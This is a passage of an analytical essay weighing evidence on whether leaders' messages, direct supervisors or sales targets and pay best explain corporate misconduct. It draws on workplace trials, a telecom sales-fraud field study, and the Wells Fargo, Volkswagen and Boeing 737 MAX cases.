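The experiment changed both the boss's kindness and the boss's attitude to earnings, so it can't show which mattered. Executives may have wanted to repay a kind boss by improving the company's results, as social exchange theory would predict. Or they may have thought that a boss who was relaxed about earnings wouldn't object to a small adjustment. A company would need a different remedy in each case. The experiment didn't test the effect of telling people that false reports are unacceptable, so it doesn't show that a strict tone on honesty backfires.

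### Trials in workplaces

Safety researchers have run randomized trials with real managers. Zohar and Polachek (2014) tried to change how supervisors talked to their workers. Seven to nine workers per supervisor described their most recent conversation with that supervisor, including how much it dealt with safety as well as production. Supervisors in the treatment group received two individual feedback sessions over a 12-week program, based on these descriptions, while the control group received none. Workers in the treatment group later reported safer behavior and a stronger emphasis on safety, and their scores on independent safety audits improved.

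This trial is some of the best evidence that a supervisor's everyday messages affect conduct, because the audits do not depend on what workers think of the boss. Still, the supervisors knew that someone was asking their workers about them, and they may have begun to check equipment more often as well as talk about it. The trial concerned direct supervisors, so it does not show that a chief executive's speech would have the same effect.

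Tucker and Singer (2015) randomly chose hospitals for an 18-month program in which senior managers visited the wards, watched staff work, asked for ideas and were supposed to help solve the problems they found. Nineteen hospitals took part. On average, the program lowered staff's ratings of whether performance was improving. Results were better where senior managers took responsibility for getting problems solved, and where staff started with easy problems.

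Visits could do harm if the problems staff report go unfixed. A nurse who tells an executive about a broken medication cabinet and finds it still broken three months later may conclude that such problems are not a priority for the hospital. But Tucker and Singer did not randomly decide which hospitals followed up, and well-run wards may have found follow-up easier. The trial also measured staff's opinions of performance, not how often they broke rules.

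### From the laboratory to the firm

The cheating experiments used small sums and people who would never work together again. Participants in the last Fischer experiment could gain at most £1.50 from false claims, and the die rollers in Birmingham earned about £20 each for a two-hour session. None of the die rollers could be caught, whereas a clerk who forges a signature may lose her job. In a firm, fear of punishment could weaken the effect of a leader's words, or strengthen it if employees learn from those words which offenses the firm will overlook.

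d'Adda and colleagues think that real leaders probably have more influence than theirs did, because they can also set an example and decide who joins and who leaves. That is plausible, but real employees also have other evidence to go on. The workers in Birmingham knew almost nothing about their leader, and those whose leader could only send messages had no bonuses or promotions to compare with them, as the managers at the farm-machinery firm did.

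## Whether supervisors, targets and pay matter more: Wells Fargo, Volkswagen and Boeing

A bank clerk may hear the chief executive talk about integrity once a year, but her branch manager talks to her about sales every day, writes her performance review and can probably get her fired. If the two messages conflict, she has good reason to listen to the manager. On the third view, a chief executive can therefore be sincere and still have little effect.

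Some research on leaders fits this view. In the departments that Mayer and colleagues surveyed, rule-breaking was more closely related to ratings of supervisors than to ratings of top managers. In Zohar and Polachek's trial, workers behaved more safely after their supervisors received feedback.

An experiment in Strategic Finance, a magazine for management accountants, compared the two levels directly and points the other way. The participants were 110 people with accounting experience, 86 of them students. They played the controller of a product line with disappointing earnings and recommended how many years the company should spread the cost of its equipment over. The company used eight, and a longer period would raise reported profit. The chief executive and the controller's immediate boss, a product line director, each either ruled out cutting corners or accepted it. The average recommendations,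 in years, were:

| | Director ruled out cutting corners | Director accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive ruled it out | 8.41 | 8.38 |
| Chief executive accepted it | 8.94 | 8.48 |

The figure rose by about half a year when only the chief executive approved, and did not rise when only the director approved. But when both approved, it was only 0.07 years higher than when both disapproved, which is odd if people simply follow their leaders. Perhaps some accountants resisted when everyone above them seemed lax. The director was also fictional, and so could not cut anyone's bonus or follow up on the numbers.

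### How managers turned a target into fake sales

Real supervisors can do both. *Middle Managers and Corruptive Routine Translation* (den Nieuwenboer, Vieira da Cunha and Treviño, 2017) studied a unit of a large telecommunications company that sold smaller products by phone. One of the researchers spent 15 months there, shadowing salespeople for 273 days and conducting more than 100 formal interviews. According to Ethical Systems' *Middle Meddling*, he had come to watch the company introduce a sales IT system and found the cheating by accident.

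The company wanted to save money, since field salespeople cost $225 more per customer contact than desk staff. The plan went wrong in several steps:

1. Top managers set targets for sales and for sales work, such as calls to customers. The targets were out of reach. As Treviño explains in Penn State's *Middle managers may turn to unethical behavior to face unrealistic expectations*, staff lacked training and there were too few customers and too few hours in the day.
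2. Middle managers earned bonuses based on their staff's results. The researchers saw none of them tell top managers that the targets were unrealistic.
3. The managers looked for weak points in the way the company measured performance. They counted internal calls and emails as sales calls. They told staff to log customers' routine orders as sales, and to wait a few days before closing each one, because real sales almost never happened in a day.
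4. They made a deal with the field salespeople. Desk staff took over their paperwork and claimed some of their smaller sales in return.
5. They ranked staff on public whiteboards and shamed those who held back.
6. They hid the scheme. Diepenbrock (2017), in *Study sheds light on how, why middle managers can coerce employees*, describes managers who chose which employees would meet senior managers, and who urged staff at a company function to act drunk and wander off so that they wouldn't have to talk to them.

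Research on goals predicts that people give up on targets they think are impossible. Most of the salespeople wanted to give up on theirs, but their managers wouldn't let them. Most also knew that the cheating was wrong, and many called it fraud, so they would have learned nothing new from a speech about honesty. Top managers believed the false figures and cut back field sales, which were real.

This is strong evidence about how a target can lead to fraud, because the researcher watched it happen. It is weaker evidence about which part of the pressure mattered most, because targets, bonuses, shaming and fear of losing the job were all present and there was no similar unit with reachable targets for comparison. Managers also rework instructions for better reasons. In a paper in the Journal of Management Studies, branch managers departed from head office's rules partly because the audit rules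 were too loose for their demanding customers.

The scandals at Wells Fargo, Volkswagen and Boeing involved far more people. For each company, it helps to ask what top leaders said, what they rewarded or threatened, what they knew, and who passed the pressure down.

### Wells Fargo: one chief executive, different regions

Employees at Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The most detailed description is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which four of the bank's independent directors prepared with a law firm. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, calls such investigations only nominally independent. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, thought the directors had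 largely ignored the board's own role. The directors had an interest in blaming executives, so the report's figures, most of which came from the bank's records through outside consultants, are more trustworthy than its verdicts.

Much of what Wells Fargo's leaders said would have satisfied an auditor. They had a "Vision & Values" statement, trained staff in sales ethics and dismissed people who broke the rules. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the bank's regional branches since 2002, wrote in 2004 that a bank that pushed free extra accounts and paid bankers only for daily sales was "asking for trouble."

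But they rewarded selling. Managers called the annual sales goals "50/50 plans" because only half the regions were expected to meet them. Daily reports ranked districts against one another, and people who sold a lot got promoted. In early 2012 a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn an extra $250 a quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Employees who admitted misconduct rarely mentioned this money and instead described pressure to hit their sales numbers. They had a motive to blame pressure rather than greed, but Wells Fargo's directors found other evidence that supported their account. Targets that a manager enforces may therefore matter more than bonuses, although the third view usually treats them together.

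Between January 2011 and March 2016, Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees for sales violations. Consultants identified 1,534,280 deposit accounts, opened between May 2011 and July 2015, that customers may not have authorized. Staff may have moved customers' money into these accounts to make them look used, a practice called simulated funding.

Senior people had plenty of warning. An internal investigator wrote in 2004 that cases of sales manipulation had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. John Stumpf, the chief executive from 2007 to 2016, learned in late 2013 that the branches were dismissing about 1,000 people a year for such violations. That was about 1 percent of the staff, and he took it as a sign that the other 99 percent were behaving properly. Tolstedt and her risk officer kept dismissal figures from the board, which learned of the 5,300 dismissals only in September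 2016. When a regional head, Lisa Stevens, discussed the sales goals with the bank's chief risk officer, Tolstedt told her to stop.

In 2020 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $3 billion to settle with the Justice Department and the SEC, and Stumpf accepted a $17.5 million penalty and a lifetime ban from banking. Tolstedt pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination. The settlements and the plea don't show that either of them wanted fake accounts. Sales pressure reached staff through regional, district and branch managers, and employees often accused branch managers of directing the misconduct.

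Every region had the same chief executive, so his tone alone cannot explain why some were much worse than others. The Los Angeles and Orange County region had the most accounts with signs of simulated funding relative to its staff numbers, and Arizona ranked third. Pam Conboy took Arizona from last to first in the bank's sales rankings within two years, using methods that many other regions did not copy. Witnesses credited some sound management but also intense pressure, including several calls a day about sales. They also said that she or her subordinates encouraged bankers to sell customers duplicate accounts.

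One manager's move allows a rough version of the test that Hagendorff and colleagues ran on bank executives. Shelley Freeman ran Los Angeles for Wells Fargo until 2009. In those years, customers there funded their new accounts less often than the bank's customers in general, which suggests that many hadn't wanted them. After she left, Los Angeles did better than the bank as a whole. She went to Florida, where by September 2012 customers were funding only about 71 percent of new accounts, compared with about 77 percent across the bank. She may have taken her methods with her, but Florida had also just been through a merger with another bank. Los Angeles also became the center of simulated funding under her successor, though its funding rate still looked better after the consultants removed the suspect accounts.

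The size of the regional gap also depends on the measure. California had by far the most allegations of sales misconduct, but per employee it was among the five worst states. Targets may also have been harder to meet in some regions. Some regional leaders blamed the West Coast's problems partly on its history of rapid sales growth, which head office was determined to continue. The comparison shows that something below the chief executive mattered, but it can't separate the regional manager's effect from that of the targets or the local market.

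Comparing regions also cannot show that Stumpf had no effect, because it would miss any effect he had on all of them equally. If his enthusiasm for selling had doubled misconduct everywhere, Arizona would still have looked just as bad relative to the others.

Quarterly allegations of misconduct at Wells Fargo rose from 288 in mid-2007 to 1,469 in late 2013, then fell to 958 by early 2016, while Stumpf remained chief executive and Tolstedt ran the branches. The bank lowered its goals modestly from 2013 and watched staff more closely after the *Los Angeles Times* exposed the practices that year. Conduct can apparently improve without new leaders, though either easier targets or fear of getting caught may explain the improvement. The newspaper stories may also have prompted more people to report misconduct, which would exaggerate the peak.

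### Volkswagen: engineers who objected

Volkswagen's managers had a target of building a diesel engine that would attract enough customers in the United States and meet the country's tightening limits on nitrogen oxides. In the Department of Justice's 2017 *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, Volkswagen admitted that supervisors realized they could not do both, and that engineers working for them wrote software that recognized the official test and ran the emissions controls properly only then. On the road, the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the legal limit. The company sold about 585,000 cars with such software in the United States.

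Some engineers objected. In November 2006 they explained the software to a supervisor in charge of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. He decided to go ahead and told them, in effect, not to get caught. His successor approved the project after a heated meeting in 2007. In 2013, after engineers questioned an improved version of the software, the head of engine development for the whole company authorized it.

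The engineers, like the telecom salespeople, knew there was a problem, and their bosses overruled them, which fits the third view. But the man who approved the 2013 version soon supervised about 10,000 people, and an engineer several levels below him presumably saw him as part of top leadership. Whether this case is about supervisors or leaders therefore depends on the employee's position in the company.

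A hint from a person in authority could be enough to get employees to delete documents. In August 2015, shortly before an order to preserve documents took effect, a company lawyer advised engineers to check what documents they had. Several took him to mean that they should delete them, and about 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi deleted thousands of files. That same month, one employee broke with the cover-up, ignoring instructions and telling California regulators that some cars controlled emissions differently during tests.

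The management board's role is much less certain. Selling diesels in America was an important strategic goal, and Volkswagen advertised them as "clean." But the supervisors in the agreed facts all ranked below the board, and those facts include no bonus or threat of dismissal that would explain the cheating.

Prosecutors have pursued people at several levels of Volkswagen. The US Department of Justice announced the indictment of six executives and employees in January 2017, in *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Rupert Stadler, Audi's former chief executive and a member of Volkswagen's board, admitted to a Munich court in 2023 that after the scandal broke he had failed to stop sales of manipulated cars. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison. Martin Winterkorn, the chief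 executive until 2015, has denied wrongdoing. His trial opened in September 2024 but soon stopped because of his health, leaving the allegations undecided.

### Boeing: schedule pressure and design error

Boeing is harder to explain with any of the three views, because some of what went wrong was ordinary error. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading.

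Investigators for the Democratic majority on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the Boeing 737 MAX crashes on engineers' faulty technical assumptions, a lack of transparency by management and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) adds production pressure and a culture of concealment.

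Some of the pressure came from the top. Rick Larsen, who chaired the House aviation subcommittee, said in WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* that senior managers had signaled to employees that the schedule mattered more than safety by putting countdown clocks in conference rooms. Managers also had a financial reason to make the MAX seem as much like the older 737 as possible, because Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the airline's pilots needed simulator training.

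Pressure of this kind could explain why people kept quiet about problems, but it explains the design less well. Even engineers with plenty of time can misjudge how quickly pilots will react, and better oversight might have caught the mistake whatever its cause.

Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time, told Congress in October 2019 that he had heard about a test pilot's worrying messages before the second crash but had learned the details only recently. His testimony is about what he knew after the planes were in service, so it doesn't show whether he influenced their design.

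Later findings fit the third view somewhat better. In February 2024, an expert panel that reviewed Boeing for the FAA reported a "disconnect" between senior management and other employees on safety culture. Some employees doubted that they could report problems without retaliation, so even if leaders were sincere about safety, they had not convinced everyone. After a fuselage panel blew out of a MAX in flight in January 2024, the National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2025 that Boeing had failed to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight.

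### Are targets part of tone?

Defenders of the first view can reply that someone at the top chose the targets. Linda Treviño and her coauthors on the telecom study make much the same point in an essay in *Transforming Culture in Financial Services* (2018), published by the FCA, the British financial regulator. They argue that leaders create the systems that measure and reward performance, and that if those systems count only results, employees conclude that only results matter. On this reasoning, Wells Fargo's branch managers passed on the leaders' message accurately when they demanded more sales, and the "Vision & Values" statement was misleading.

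The reply is convincing for Wells Fargo. Tolstedt and her head of planning were responsible for the goals, and Tolstedt kept them high after regional leaders warned her about the effects. She also held Conboy up as a model, and the bank sent other regional leaders to study Conboy's methods. The reply is weaker for the telecom company, whose top managers set bad targets and failed to check the results but seem not to have known that staff were cheating.

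It also makes the first view hard to refute. Suppose leaders preach honesty but set harsh targets, and a scandal follows. A believer in tone can say the targets showed what the leaders really wanted. If there had been no scandal, the believer could have credited the preaching. To avoid this, researchers would have to score leaders' words, example, discipline and targets separately, before they knew which companies had cheated.

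A board needs to distinguish the effect of leaders from the effect of targets so it can decide whether to replace the chief executive or the targets. Wells Fargo changed both at almost the same time. It replaced Tolstedt in July 2016 and abolished product sales goals on October 1, and Stumpf resigned on October 12. If conduct improved after that, nobody could tell which change was responsible. The die-roll experiment in Birmingham separated leaders' messages from their power to pay bonuses, but its leaders hardly used bonuses to reward lying.

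### Cases chosen because they failed

People study Wells Fargo, Volkswagen and Boeing because something went badly wrong there, so these cases are a poor guide to how often the same pressure does no harm. If, hypothetically, 80 percent of large companies set targets their staff considered nearly impossible, and those targets had no effect on misconduct, three scandals picked at random would still all involve such targets about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). Finding pressure in every scandal is weak evidence that it causes misconduct unless companies without scandals have less of it. The Treadway Commission had the same problem with its 119 fraud actions.

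Hindsight also makes these cases harder to interpret. A countdown clock in a conference room looks sinister after two crashes, but it would probably have seemed like routine project management if the MAX had flown safely. Investigators also have little reason to examine a company where a harsh boss set a tough target and employees met it honestly.

A single case can still disprove a sweeping claim. The telecom study refutes the idea that people cheat only when they fail to see that it is wrong, and its researcher saw managers invent and hide the scheme, which no questionnaire would have captured. The regional figures from Wells Fargo are somewhat more informative because they include places where staff behaved better under the same chief executive. A proper test would need to compare strict and lenient leaders across many companies or branches with equally hard targets, including those where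 no misconduct occurred.
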